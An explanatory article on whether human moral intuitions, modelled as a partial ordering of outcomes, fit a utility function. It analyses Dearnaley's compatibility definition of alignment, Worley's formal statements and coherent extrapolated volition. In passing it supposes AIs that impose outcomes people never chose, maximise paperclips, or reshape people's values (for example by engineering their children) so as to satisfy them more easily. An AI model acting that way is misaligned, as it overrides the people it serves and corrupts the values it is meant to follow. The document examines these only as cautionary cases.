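# Alignment as compatibility with a partial ordering of outcomes, and whether moral intuitions fit a utility function

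## What are moral intuitions, orderings and utility functions?

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence whose aims fit what people value. This requires describing what people value in a form a machine can use. Economists and decision theorists mostly use a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Human moral judgement may not take that form. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on what an AI should learn about human values, treats moral intuitions as an approximate partial ordering of outcomes. This is weaker than a utility function because it can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, so a great many utility functions are compatible with it. On this approach, an AI is aligned if its utility function agrees with the partial ordering wherever one outcome is ranked above another, and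 it may rank the remaining pairs either way.

### Moral intuitions

A moral intuition is an immediate judgement that something is morally right or wrong, or better or worse than something else, which the person does not infer from a stated theory. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, gives the example of torturing a cat: someone who considers the act judges straight away that it would be wrong, without consulting any other belief. "Immediate" here means without inference, not necessarily fast, because a person may need to study a complicated case for a long time before its features are clear. Intuitions can also be learned, since a religious upbringing or years of commitment to a moral theory can shape what seems obvious to a person.

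General beliefs are a borderline case. "Killing a person is wrong" is an intuition for someone who finds it compelling in itself, but a conclusion for someone who generalised it from particular cases or deduced it from what God prohibits.

People have moral intuitions about acts, outcomes and general principles. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* starts from a list of test cases that includes all three. Some concern acts, such as whether you may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and whether you may push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Another compares a world where ten billion people have a high quality of life with one where vastly more people have lives barely worth living but the total welfare is larger, and the question is whether the second world is better. The list also includes a principle about chains of comparisons: when A beats B and B beats C,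 A must be better than C. Only the comparison of worlds is directly about ranking outcomes. Judgements about acts have to be translated into judgements about outcomes before they can contribute to a ranking. The principle concerns how any ranking should be structured, and a person can find it compelling and still make particular judgements that violate it.

Philosophers disagree about how much to trust moral intuitions. McMahan quotes Peter Singer's suggestion that they probably derive from discarded religious systems, warped views of sex and customs that once helped a group to survive, so it would be best to forget them. McMahan is more sympathetic to treating some intuitions as reliable starting points that can be corrected later. Researchers can study whether intuitions are consistent with one another without settling whether they are true.

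### Outcomes and comparisons

An outcome is a way things could turn out, described fully enough to include everything that matters to the comparison. Less complete descriptions can make a comparison ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. The statement ignores the possibility of having both, and it may mean one thing for a person without pets and another for a person who already has a cat. "Freedom is better than cohesion" has the same problems. Two complete outcomes cannot both happen, so a comparison between them has a single meaning.

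Strict preference, written x ≻ y, means that someone judges x better than y. Nobody can consistently hold both x ≻ y and y ≻ x. Indifference, written x ~ y, means that someone judges the two equally good. Philosophers distinguish preferences in the sense of personal wishes from impersonal claims that one thing is better than another, but both seem to follow the same logic, so the symbols can also express moral judgements.

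Being equally good is a stricter relation than being hard to tell apart. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If that made neighbours equally good, the first and last cups would be equally good too, but anyone who dislikes sweet coffee would prefer the first.

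Two outcomes are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells the usual example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. But neither seems better even after that improvement, so the original two careers were not equally good.

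The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small improvement argument, and not everyone accepts it. The careers may have a ranking that nobody knows, or "better" may be vague in the way "bald" is, so that one of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) holds but it is indeterminate which. Chang thinks the argument works, but also that a fourth relation, being "on a par", may hold between such things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "incommensurable" for any two things when neither is better and they are not equally good, and keeps "incomparable" for pairs that stand in no positive relation of value. Raz uses the two words interchangeably.

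### Orderings, and an example with six worlds

A ranking is transitive if, whenever x is better than y and y is better than z, x is better than z. It is complete if it covers every pair, one way or the other or as equally good. A cycle is a chain of judgements that returns to its start, such as x over y, y over z, z over x. A partial ordering is transitive and free of cycles, but it may leave some pairs unranked. (Given that nothing is better than itself, transitivity is enough to exclude cycles: from x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x it would follow that x ≻ x.)

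Suppose a person considers six ways the future could go, and that the person's moral intuitions rank them like this:

| | Outcome | Better than | Unranked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Flourishing, with much individual freedom | S, D, E | C, N |
| C | Flourishing, with much social cohesion | S, D, E | F, N |
| S | Today's world | D, E | N |
| D | Lasting subjugation | E | N |
| E | Extinction | none | N |
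| N | A world so strange that intuition is silent | none | F, C, S, D, E |

Four judgements generate the whole ordering: F ≻ S, C ≻ S, S ≻ D and D ≻ E. Five more follow by transitivity, such as F ≻ E. Six outcomes make 15 pairs, so the person ranks 9 of them and leaves 6 unranked, namely F with C, and N with each of the others. This order is a stipulation, and some people would rank extinction above lasting subjugation.

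N also shows that incomparable outcomes are not equally good. It is incomparable with both S and D. If it were as good as each of them, S and D would be equally good, but the person judges that S is better.

The two kinds of gap in the table have different causes. The person understands both F and C but has trouble comparing freedom and cohesion on one scale, whereas they have no basis for an intuition about N. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences sorts gaps by how they might close. Some have a single resolution, which more reflection or information would reveal. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Some may never close, because the advantages on each side can't be measured on a common scale. The entry gives the destruction of the pyramids at Giza versus the extinction of the giant panda as a possible example. It is not obvious which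 description fits the gap between F and C.

Whether a person with gaps in their preferences is making a mistake depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preferences are just choices, or dispositions to choose, then they are automatically complete, because a person who faces two options must end up with one of them. If preferences are judgements about which option is better, a person can fail to have one. It is doubtful, for example, that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers therefore hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but does not require them to make more. Moral intuitions are judgements, so the second reading applies to them.

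### Utility functions that carry only order

"Utility" once meant pleasure, but in its modern sense it is only a number that stands for a place in a ranking. If we leave out C and N for now, the rest form a complete ordering, F ≻ S ≻ D ≻ E. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent this ordering, and so do 1,000, 2, 1 and 0. Economists call this kind of utility function ordinal. It represents only the order, so the gap of 998 between F and S in the second list has no meaning.

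For a finite set of outcomes, an ordinal utility function that matches the ranking exactly exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. The person's ranking of all six worlds has no such function because it is incomplete. The person neither treats F and C as equally good nor ranks one above the other, but any utility function must do one or the other, because the numbers it assigns to them are either equal or unequal. A compatible utility function has to respect only the nine comparisons that the person does make.

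When there are infinitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ordering may have no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that such an ordering has a continuous utility function if the ordering is continuous, meaning that very small changes to two outcomes never flip a strict ranking, and if the space of outcomes is not too large (technically, countably many open regions must be enough to build all the others). A ranking that puts the smallest gain in freedom above any amount of wealth, and uses wealth only to break ties, violates continuity. If freedom and wealth both vary continuously, no utility function, continuous or not, can represent that ranking.

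### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An ordering of outcomes is not enough to rank choices that involve risk. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the choice is between S for certain and a lottery with an even chance of F or E. S has a value of 2 on both sets of numbers, but the lottery averages 1.5 on the first set and 500 on the second. Both sets represent the same ordering, so the ordering alone doesn't determine whether S or the lottery is better. That also depends on how much better F is than S, compared with how much better S is than E.

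Lotteries can also supply the missing information. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory illustrates it with holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75. The choice of end points is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and doesn't change the relative sizes of the differences. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, which is again three quarters of the way up.

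The same method separates two people who agree about the order of the six worlds. Give E the number 0 and F the number 1. One person finds today's world exactly as good as a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of F and a 25 per cent chance of extinction, so for that person S has a utility of 0.75. A more cautious person would want the chance of F to be 99.9 per cent, which puts S at 0.999. Offer both a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of F and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 on either scale. The first person should take it and the second should refuse. Nothing in the ordering of the worlds would have revealed that they disagree. (Even people whose numbers match exactly may differ in how much they care, since each scale has its own zero and unit.)

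All this assumes that people judge lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences make that assumption correct. There are four axioms, and they apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person ranks one above the other or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
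3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when the person mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third thing.

The theorem is that, for a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

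The last two axioms are less familiar, and both have critics. Under continuity, someone who ranks F above S and S above E must accept that some chance of extinction, perhaps minute, is worth taking to get F instead of S. A person who thinks no such risk is ever acceptable rejects the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds to a smaller version of this objection by noting that many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, yet would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

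Independence has a famous counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais, which the entry presents using 100 tickets. You can take $2,400 for certain or draw a ticket, where 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. You then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the larger prize. If u is utility, the first choice requires that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both. Decision theorists still disagree about whether to reject the choices or the axiom.

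A partial ordering keeps transitivity and drops completeness. The six-world ordering does not include lotteries, so it neither satisfies nor breaks the other two axioms. If the person also compares lotteries, independence can stay as it is. Continuity may have to be weaker, because there could be a range of probabilities at which a gamble on F and E is incomparable with S, rather than a single probability at which the two are equally good. The person cannot say at any probability whether a chance of F, with extinction otherwise, would be just as good as N, so the method used to assign S a number cannot assign one to N.

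## What does the proposal say, and where does it come from?

Roger Dearnaley, an independent AI alignment researcher in Cambridge and a former AI engineer, wrote the essay that treats moral intuitions as a partial ordering. He posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed alignment. The essay is dated 23 December 2025 on LessWrong's *Evolutionary Psychology* index page.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* is about value learning, in which an AI learns what people value by studying them instead of working from a finished list. Dearnaley imagines AIs that are nearly aligned, want to become fully aligned, and ask their makers what "human values" means. He answers that human values are the preferences about outcomes that people evolved as adaptations. Some of these serve a person's own interests and those of close relatives, such as wanting all the money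 in every bank vault. Others, including moral intuitions, are compromises that let unrelated people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to someone else.

Dearnaley argues that an AI should serve these values because it is a tool. The biologist Richard Dawkins called the things an animal builds its "extended phenotype". A beaver's dam is as much a product of the beaver's evolution as its teeth are, and it benefits the family that built it. Dearnaley considers an AI part of the human extended phenotype in the same way, and argues that it should benefit everyone and not just its makers, because people who live in large groups have a sense of fairness in which every member counts.

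Dearnaley aims to describe people's evolved moral intuitions, and leaves aside whether they are correct. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines the worry that the evolutionary origins of our values may count against them. Dearnaley's approach partly answers this worry, because he can describe values without justifying them, although anyone deciding whether to build an AI around those values might need a justification. He also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. He is defining what value learning should look for, and expects the AIs to do most of the research.

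The partial ordering comes from the evolved machinery that people share, so the definition is narrower than "whatever people find intuitive". This machinery underlies each person's intuitions without fully determining them. A conviction that someone owes to a religious upbringing would not count on its own. The ordering is difficult to observe because any answer a person gives to a moral question mixes what they inherited with what they learned.

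### Why the ordering has gaps

Dearnaley gives two reasons why evolved intuitions leave some outcomes unranked. The first is that societies disagree about how to balance individual rights and group cohesion, and he thinks evolution would favour this flexibility in a species that lives in many environments. The second is that people have no evolved intuitions about unfamiliar subjects such as category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) or the geography of Jupiter's moons, and nobody could use evolutionary theory to predict well any intuition they did have.

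In the six-world example, unfamiliarity explains the gaps around the strange world N. The gap between F (flourishing with much freedom) and C (flourishing with much cohesion) came from one person's trouble in comparing them, but under Dearnaley's explanation it could also arise if nobody had that trouble. If half of all people ranked F above C and the other half ranked C above F, the shared ordering would still have a gap. He says the ordering contains what "the great majority" agree on, but doesn't say how large a majority he means.

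More information might fill some of these gaps. In a reply to a commenter, Dearnaley supposes that people who grew up in a dangerous society reliably give more weight to cohesion. That tendency might itself be an adaptation, in which case it would belong in the definition as a conditional: if your society was in danger when you were young, C is better than F.

### The condition for compatibility

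Dearnaley states his condition for an aligned AI only in words. The natural formula is that a utility function U is compatible if, for every pair of outcomes x and y,

x ≻ y implies U(x) > U(y).

The implication runs in one direction only, because the AI may give x the higher number where people have no view.

For the six worlds, this comes down to four inequalities: U(F) > U(S), U(C) > U(S), U(S) > U(D) and U(D) > U(E). Here are five candidates:

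| Utility function | F | C | S | D | E | N | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers freedom to cohesion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Treats freedom and cohesion alike, avoids the strange world | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 | Yes |
| Seeks the strange world | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| Prefers extinction to subjugation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | No, since D ≻ E |
| Cares only about the strange world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No, since F ≻ S |

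There are 720 ways to rank six outcomes without ties, and 12 of them satisfy all four inequalities. F and C can go in either order above S, D and E, whose order is fixed, and N can go in any of the six positions around these five. Allowing ties adds 19 rankings. Each of the 31 rankings corresponds to infinitely many utility functions, because the gaps between the numbers can be any size.

The third row shows how permissive the condition is. An AI with that utility function would count as aligned even though it would give up a flourishing world for one that nobody has any moral intuition about.

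Dearnaley's standard example of an incompatible utility function is that of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips exist. It would rank a lifeless planet covered in paperclips above a flourishing one. He also describes a boundary region between clearly compatible and incompatible utility functions, where the fit with human intuitions is strained and some people would accept the function while others would not. The fourth row of the table plausibly belongs in this region. It contradicts the ranking of the person in the example, but some people do think extinction would be better than lasting subjugation.

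The formula doesn't allow for a boundary region, because a utility function either satisfies all the inequalities or fails at least one. Dearnaley accepts that his subject is messy but offers no measure of strain. One possible measure is how many people's judgements a utility function contradicts, and another is how strongly those people hold them. The two could produce different results for the fourth row if a small minority were horrified by it and everyone else mildly approved.

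### Worley's earlier definitions

Gordon Worley had tried to define alignment through preferences almost eight years earlier. In February 2018, *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"* (Worley, 2018) announced a formal statement of the problem that was also meant to show the limits of decision theory as a basis for it. The statement has several versions, and the first two are close to Dearnaley's condition.

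Worley starts with the simplest idea, which is that the AI and humanity should have the same utility function. He rejects it partly because an AI will probably have preferences about things that don't matter to people, such as details of its own code that make no difference to its behaviour. He then describes what he wants instead. The AI must prefer x to y if people do, must not prefer x to y if people prefer y, and may prefer either one if people have no preference. Writing U_H for the human utility function and U_A for the AI's, his Statement 1 is that for all x and y,

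U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

This formula doesn't match the description. If we leave out N, humanity could have a complete ranking that gives 3 to F and C, 2 to S, 1 to D and 0 to E. An AI that gives every outcome 0 would satisfy Statement 1, because 0 ≤ 0, even though it is indifferent between flourishing and extinction. An AI that gives 0 to extinction and 1 to everything else would also satisfy it, even though it would not care whether people were free or subjugated.

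The formula is also too strict in another respect. Humanity gives F and C the same number, so U_H(F) ≤ U_H(C) and U_H(C) ≤ U_H(F). Statement 1 then requires both U_A(F) ≤ U_A(C) and U_A(C) ≤ U_A(F), so the AI must be indifferent between F and C too. It must also be indifferent to the details of its own code. Worley rejected identical utility functions to allow such preferences, but his formula rules them out. Statement 1 lets an AI ignore distinctions that people make but not add its own, whereas the description in words requires the AI to keep people's distinctions and lets it add others.

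Strict inequalities solve both problems. If U_H(x) > U_H(y) must imply U_A(x) > U_A(y), the AI that assigns 0 to every outcome fails, because it doesn't rank F above S as the condition requires. An AI that assigns 4 to C, 3 to F, 2 to S, 1 to D and 0 to E passes even though it ranks C above F, because people are indifferent between those two and the condition applies only where they have a strict preference.

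Worley doubts that humanity has a utility function, since people's preferences are often inconsistent. His Statement 2 therefore replaces the numbers with orderings. Whenever people judge y to be at least as good as x (written x ≼ y), the AI must too. This is an improvement because where people judge neither outcome to be at least as good as the other, as with N and S, the AI can rank them in any way or not at all. But an AI that finds all outcomes equally good still satisfies the condition, and the AI must still be indifferent between any two outcomes that people judge equally good.

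One advantage of the weak inequality is that some AI can always satisfy it, since an AI that is indifferent to everything does. The strict condition cannot be met if people's judgements form a cycle, because no numbers satisfy U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x). Dearnaley's condition therefore requires human intuitions, or at least the ones people share, to be free of cycles.

Unlike Dearnaley's definition, Worley's final version requires people to know enough about the AI to tell that it shares their values. Under Dearnaley's definition, an AI can be aligned without anyone being able to tell.

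### Survival before flourishing

Dearnaley thinks the shared ordering very clearly ranks killing everyone as almost the worst possible outcome. Since extinction is also usually permanent, he concludes that an AI should treat survival as a hard constraint and pursue flourishing within it. For similar reasons, he thinks the AI should be wary of any irreversible choice that people might later regret.

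This priority goes beyond the compatibility condition. A compatible utility function must rank E below F, C, S and D, but possibly only slightly below. For example, a utility function that assigns 1,000, 2, 1 and 0 to F, S, D and E is compatible, but an AI using it would swap today's world for an even chance of flourishing or extinction, which is plainly not what Dearnaley has in mind.

Dearnaley's sequel, *Constitutional AI Alignment* (May 2026), proposes rules for an aligned AI. One is that the AI will not take even a very small avoidable risk of killing everyone. Dearnaley supports this rule with a rough estimate of the years of human life that extinction would prevent. He multiplies billions of people per star system by tens of millions of years, and then by the number of systems that humans might settle. Even if humans never leave this system, the total is at least 10¹⁶ years.

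The estimate doesn't quite support the rule. If the loss is 10¹⁶ years of life, a risk of one in 10¹⁶ has an expected loss of one year, so an AI that weighed expected losses would accept the risk to save two years. An AI with a hard constraint would refuse. Nearly any action might change the chance of extinction by some tiny amount, so differences in risk of that size would decide almost everything the constrained AI did, and flourishing would hardly ever affect its choices. A large but finite weight on survival avoids this problem and fits the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, whereas a strict priority for survival violates one of them, continuity.

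Dearnaley himself sometimes judges how large a difference is. He writes in the comments that becoming the domesticated animals of a superintelligent AI would arguably be better than extinction, "but not by much". In the six-world example, this puts D just above E. A partial ordering can rank D above E but can't record that the difference is small.

### The contrast with coherent extrapolated volition

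The essay's subtitle calls the proposal an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an older answer to the question of what an advanced AI should aim for. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced CEV. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would want if he knew the facts, is to have box B.

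Yudkowsky extends the idea from facts to character. Suppose Fred hates Steve and decides to murder him, but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. If he became less hateful, he would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. CEV applies this to everyone. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had developed further together, and it acts on the wishes that agree.

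Dearnaley finds this too loosely defined to rely on, because nobody can check whether the process would settle on an answer, or on only one. He also quotes a claim that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after publishing it. Yudkowsky's own note is milder. He wrote that he had expected a new insight to make the text outdated within weeks, that it took two days, and that he still thought the text was not far wrong. A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still presents CEV as the thing to do with an extremely advanced AI, provided its builders are extremely confident that they can align it to a complicated target.

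Both proposals rely on what people have in common, but they treat disagreement differently. When humanity's predicted wishes diverge, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the predictions become too chaotic, an early version of the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He also asks for much more agreement before the AI brings something about than before it prevents something. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry includes his remark that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and "not try to decide itself" about the others.

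Under Dearnaley's definition, an AI that decides for itself can be aligned. It may prefer C to F and build a cohesive society that can never become a free one, and its utility function would still be compatible with the partial ordering. He describes the unranked pairs as design choices open to engineers. Such an AI would go against his advice to preserve options, but that advice is separate from the definition.

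The sequel, *Constitutional AI Alignment*, comes closer to Yudkowsky's position. Dearnaley wrote it as a set of principles for training a language model. Under these principles, the model stays neutral when people argue about what their values should be. It corrects factual errors on either side and points out when a policy goes against an intuition that nearly everyone shares, as when totalitarian governments expected children to inform on their parents. It takes sides only if one position would endanger humanity, for example by making nuclear war more likely. It is cautious in very unfamiliar situations because it may be wrong about what people would value.

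These principles would stop an AI from imposing C or pursuing N, but they are hard to express in a single utility function. Giving F and C the same number does not make an AI neutral between them, since any slight improvement to C would then make the AI prefer it.

### Objections and replies

One commenter on the original essay doubted that human values could be a target at all, because people can't all pursue their values without getting in each other's way. The commenter saw more evidence for the incoherence of human values than for almost anything else. Dearnaley agreed that values conflict, but answered that his definition covers only what people mostly share. The commenter replied that a notion of value should at least let you make a decision, and that politics suggests a split closer to 50–50 on questions people can't settle individually.

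Dearnaley's answer handles disagreement between people, but every dispute removes comparisons from the ordering and makes more utility functions compatible with it. If people are evenly divided on political questions, an AI could take either side on most of them and still be aligned. The answer also doesn't help with incoherence within one person. Someone whose judgements form a cycle has ranked every pair in it, so no comparison is left for the AI to decide.

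The same commenter argued that some evolved values are dangerous, since ambition, hierarchy and dominance are as much a part of human nature as fairness, and copying them into an AI would not make it safe. Dearnaley agreed that an AI should not behave like a human. He wants it to care about human survival without having a survival instinct of its own, and the same reasoning applies to dominance. This seems right about the AI's own ambitions, but people also have preferences about which people should dominate, and those are preferences about outcomes.

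The commenter also argued that an AI that infers values from evolutionary psychology is likely to learn loyalty to a tribe, because concern for all of humanity is historically recent and unusual. Dearnaley conceded that this was true on the savannah, but replied that in a connected world with nuclear weapons, intelligent people should count the whole species as their tribe, along with its pets. The commenter pointed out that technologically advanced tribalists were destroying each other at that moment.

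Leaving disputed pairs unranked would not remove the problem. Suppose each of two groups ranks a world where it dominates above a world where both are equal. The groups disagree about every comparison between equality and domination, so the shared ordering contains none of these comparisons, and an AI that helps either group dominate is compatible with it. Dearnaley can avoid this if a shared intuition of fairness outweighs group loyalty, or if the AI corrects the loyalty because it is dangerous. His reply about nuclear weapons takes the second approach.

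He does something similar with intuitions about AI. Much of the debate was about his claim that people should not give moral weight to aligned AIs, which would not want it. Another commenter objected that, by their moral intuitions, the suffering of any sentient being matters. Dearnaley answered that such intuitions evolved for dealing with other living things and can mislead people about machines, with possibly catastrophic results. He may be right about the danger, but this means the ordering he wants an AI to follow is a corrected version of the one implied by people's intuitions.

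A third objection was that the proposal continues CEV, which was meant to correct intuitions, instead of replacing it. Dearnaley largely accepted this and admitted that the subtitle had oversimplified. He says the willingness to reflect on one's values and change them is itself an evolved human trait. His example of an evolved value that has become harmful is the taste for sugar and fat, which helped people when food was scarce and now makes many of them ill. If the AIs ask what to do about such values and there is no easy fix, he would have them consult a CEV-like extrapolation, though perhaps one extended only "by a certain distance". He doesn't specify the distance, and the ordering could change a good deal depending on it.

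A commenter on the sequel raised a harder case, in which an AI sterilises everyone, makes them immortal, and produces genetically engineered children whose preferences are easier to satisfy. Dearnaley replied that people want descendants of their own and would hate this. The commenter then suggested that the new people could still be fully human, and that a superintelligent AI could persuade existing people to agree. Dearnaley thought the result might no longer be a failure if the children were still related to their parents, but said he has no solution for an AI that alters the values it is supposed to follow. The compatibility condition takes the ordering as given, so unless the definition fixes whose intuitions count, and at what time, an AI could become compatible by changing what people find intuitive.

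## When does a compatible utility function exist?

For a finite set of outcomes, a compatible utility function exists exactly when a person's strict judgements contain no cycle. The person doesn't have to compare every pair of outcomes or notice everything that follows from their judgements. With infinitely many outcomes, an ordering without cycles may still have no compatible utility function, and some familiar moral principles produce such orderings.

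### Finitely many outcomes

A cycle of any length rules out a compatible function, because some outcome's number would have to be greater than itself. Anyone whose judgements form a cycle must give up at least one of them for a compatible function to exist.

If there is no cycle, we can construct a compatible utility function by counting. An outcome y lies below x if a chain of strict judgements leads from x down to y. Let U(x) be the number of outcomes below x. For any judgement x ≻ y, everything below y is also below x, because we can add x ≻ y to the top of any chain that starts at y. Also, y is below x but not below itself, since a chain from y back to y would be a cycle. At least one more outcome lies below x than below y, so U(x) > U(y).

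In the six-world example, extinction (E) has no outcomes below it, lasting subjugation (D) has one, today's world (S) has two, and the flourishing worlds, F and C, have three each. The strange world N also has none below it, so it gets 0, the same number as extinction. This is only because the person has never compared N with anything, not for any moral reason.

Other ways of counting are just as compatible and put N somewhere else:

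| Score | F | C | S | D | E | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes below | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the number of outcomes above | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| Number below minus number above | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

N ties with extinction in the first row, flourishing in the second and today's world in the third. Its position also depends on which other outcomes are on the list. If we add three even stranger worlds that the person considers worse than N and can't compare with anything else, the first method gives N a score of 3, the same as F, although the person still has no view about how N and F compare.

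We can check a list of judgements for cycles by crossing out every outcome that has nothing below it, then repeating this with the outcomes that remain. In the example this removes E and N, then D, then S, and finally F and C. If the process stops before every outcome is crossed out, each remaining outcome has another remaining outcome below it. There are only finitely many outcomes, so following the judgements downwards must eventually lead back to an earlier one, and the list contains a cycle.

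A compatible function need not give the same number to two outcomes judged equally good. Economists often use a stricter definition that goes back to Marcel Richter (1966) and Bezalel Peleg (1970). A Richter–Peleg function gives x a higher number than y whenever x ≻ y, and the same number whenever x ~ y. Gorno and Monteiro (2025) prove in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that if the set of outcomes is finite or countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), such a function exists exactly when no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict one.

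A row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, shows the difference between a Richter–Peleg function and a compatible one. Suppose someone calls all neighbouring cups equally good but prefers the first cup to the last. A Richter–Peleg function would have to give all the cups the same number and also give the first a higher number than the last, which is impossible. A compatible function exists because it can give neighbouring cups slightly different numbers. For example, it could give each cup minus its number of grains of sugar.

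### Complete rankings that extend the ordering

A compatible utility function without ties ranks all the outcomes strictly. Of the 12 strict rankings that extend the six-world ordering, two put N above every other world and two put it below extinction. N is above today's world in six of the 12 and below it in the other six.

The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of outcomes that people have no intuitions about. A seventh outcome that is unranked against the other six could go in any of seven positions, which makes 84 rankings. Ten such outcomes would make about 349 billion, all compatible with the same nine comparisons.

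Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial ordering extends to a complete one. For a finite set, the proof works by ranking one unranked pair at a time. N and S are unranked, for example, so we can put N above S, and transitivity then puts N above D and E as well. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle using the new comparison would need a chain from S down to N, and S and N would then already have been ranked. N is still unranked against F and C, so we rank one of those pairs next and continue until every pair is ranked.

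For an infinite set, the process may never end. Szpilrajn's theorem still holds, but its proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, to show that an extension exists without describing one.

The first step could just as well have put S above N. For every unranked pair, some complete extensions rank it one way and some the other, so the comparisons shared by all the extensions are exactly those in the original ordering. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one extension over another, so engineers can't use it to decide how an AI should rank F against C.

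### Infinitely many outcomes

If infinitely many outcomes lie below both x and y, both counts are infinite, so counting can't rank one above the other. If the outcomes are countable, we can number them 1, 2, 3, … and give outcome n a weight of 1/2ⁿ. Let U(x) be the total weight of all outcomes below x. This total is at most 1, and if x ≻ y, U(x) exceeds U(y) by at least the weight of y.

This doesn't work for sets too large to number, such as all the real numbers between 0 and 1. The standard counterexample is the ranking that puts freedom first and uses wealth only to break ties. Economists call it lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. It is complete, transitive and free of cycles. Gorno and Monteiro give the proof that it has no compatible function when both quantities vary continuously from 0 to 1:

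1. For each level of freedom t, the world with freedom t and wealth 1 is better than the world with freedom t and wealth 0. A compatible function would have to leave a gap between their two numbers.
2. The gaps for different levels of freedom can't overlap, because even the poorest world at a higher level is better than the richest world at a lower one.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and gaps that don't overlap contain different fractions. Each level of freedom would therefore have its own fraction.
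4. The fractions are countable, but the levels of freedom are not, so there are not enough fractions.

Dearnaley's priority for survival may run into this problem. If survival is a yes-or-no matter, a compatible utility function could score flourishing from 0 to 1 and add 2 whenever humanity survives. But he also wants an AI to avoid even very small risks of extinction. If an AI ranks its options first by the probability of extinction and then by how much people flourish, and both vary continuously, no utility function is compatible with its ranking.

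A person who makes fewer comparisons can avoid the problem. Suppose one world is better than another only if it has at least as much freedom and wealth and more of at least one of them. Then freedom plus wealth is a compatible utility function. The lexicographic ranking is also a complete extension of this partial ordering. Szpilrajn's theorem therefore guarantees that a complete extension exists, but a given extension may be one that no real-valued function can represent.

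A transitive ordering of any size has a Richter–Peleg function exactly when there is a countable list of yes-or-no tests that meets two conditions. If an outcome passes a test, every outcome at least as good must pass it too, and whenever x ≻ y, x must pass at least one test that y fails. Gorno and Monteiro trace this condition to a 1989 result by Herden. Given such a list, we can define U(x) as the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every test n that x passes. Conversely, any Richter–Peleg function U supplies a list, with the test "is U(x) greater than q?" for each fraction q. The lexicographic ranking fails the condition because it needs a separate test for each level of freedom, and there are too many levels for a countable list. Gorno and Monteiro extend the result to judgements that are not transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict one.

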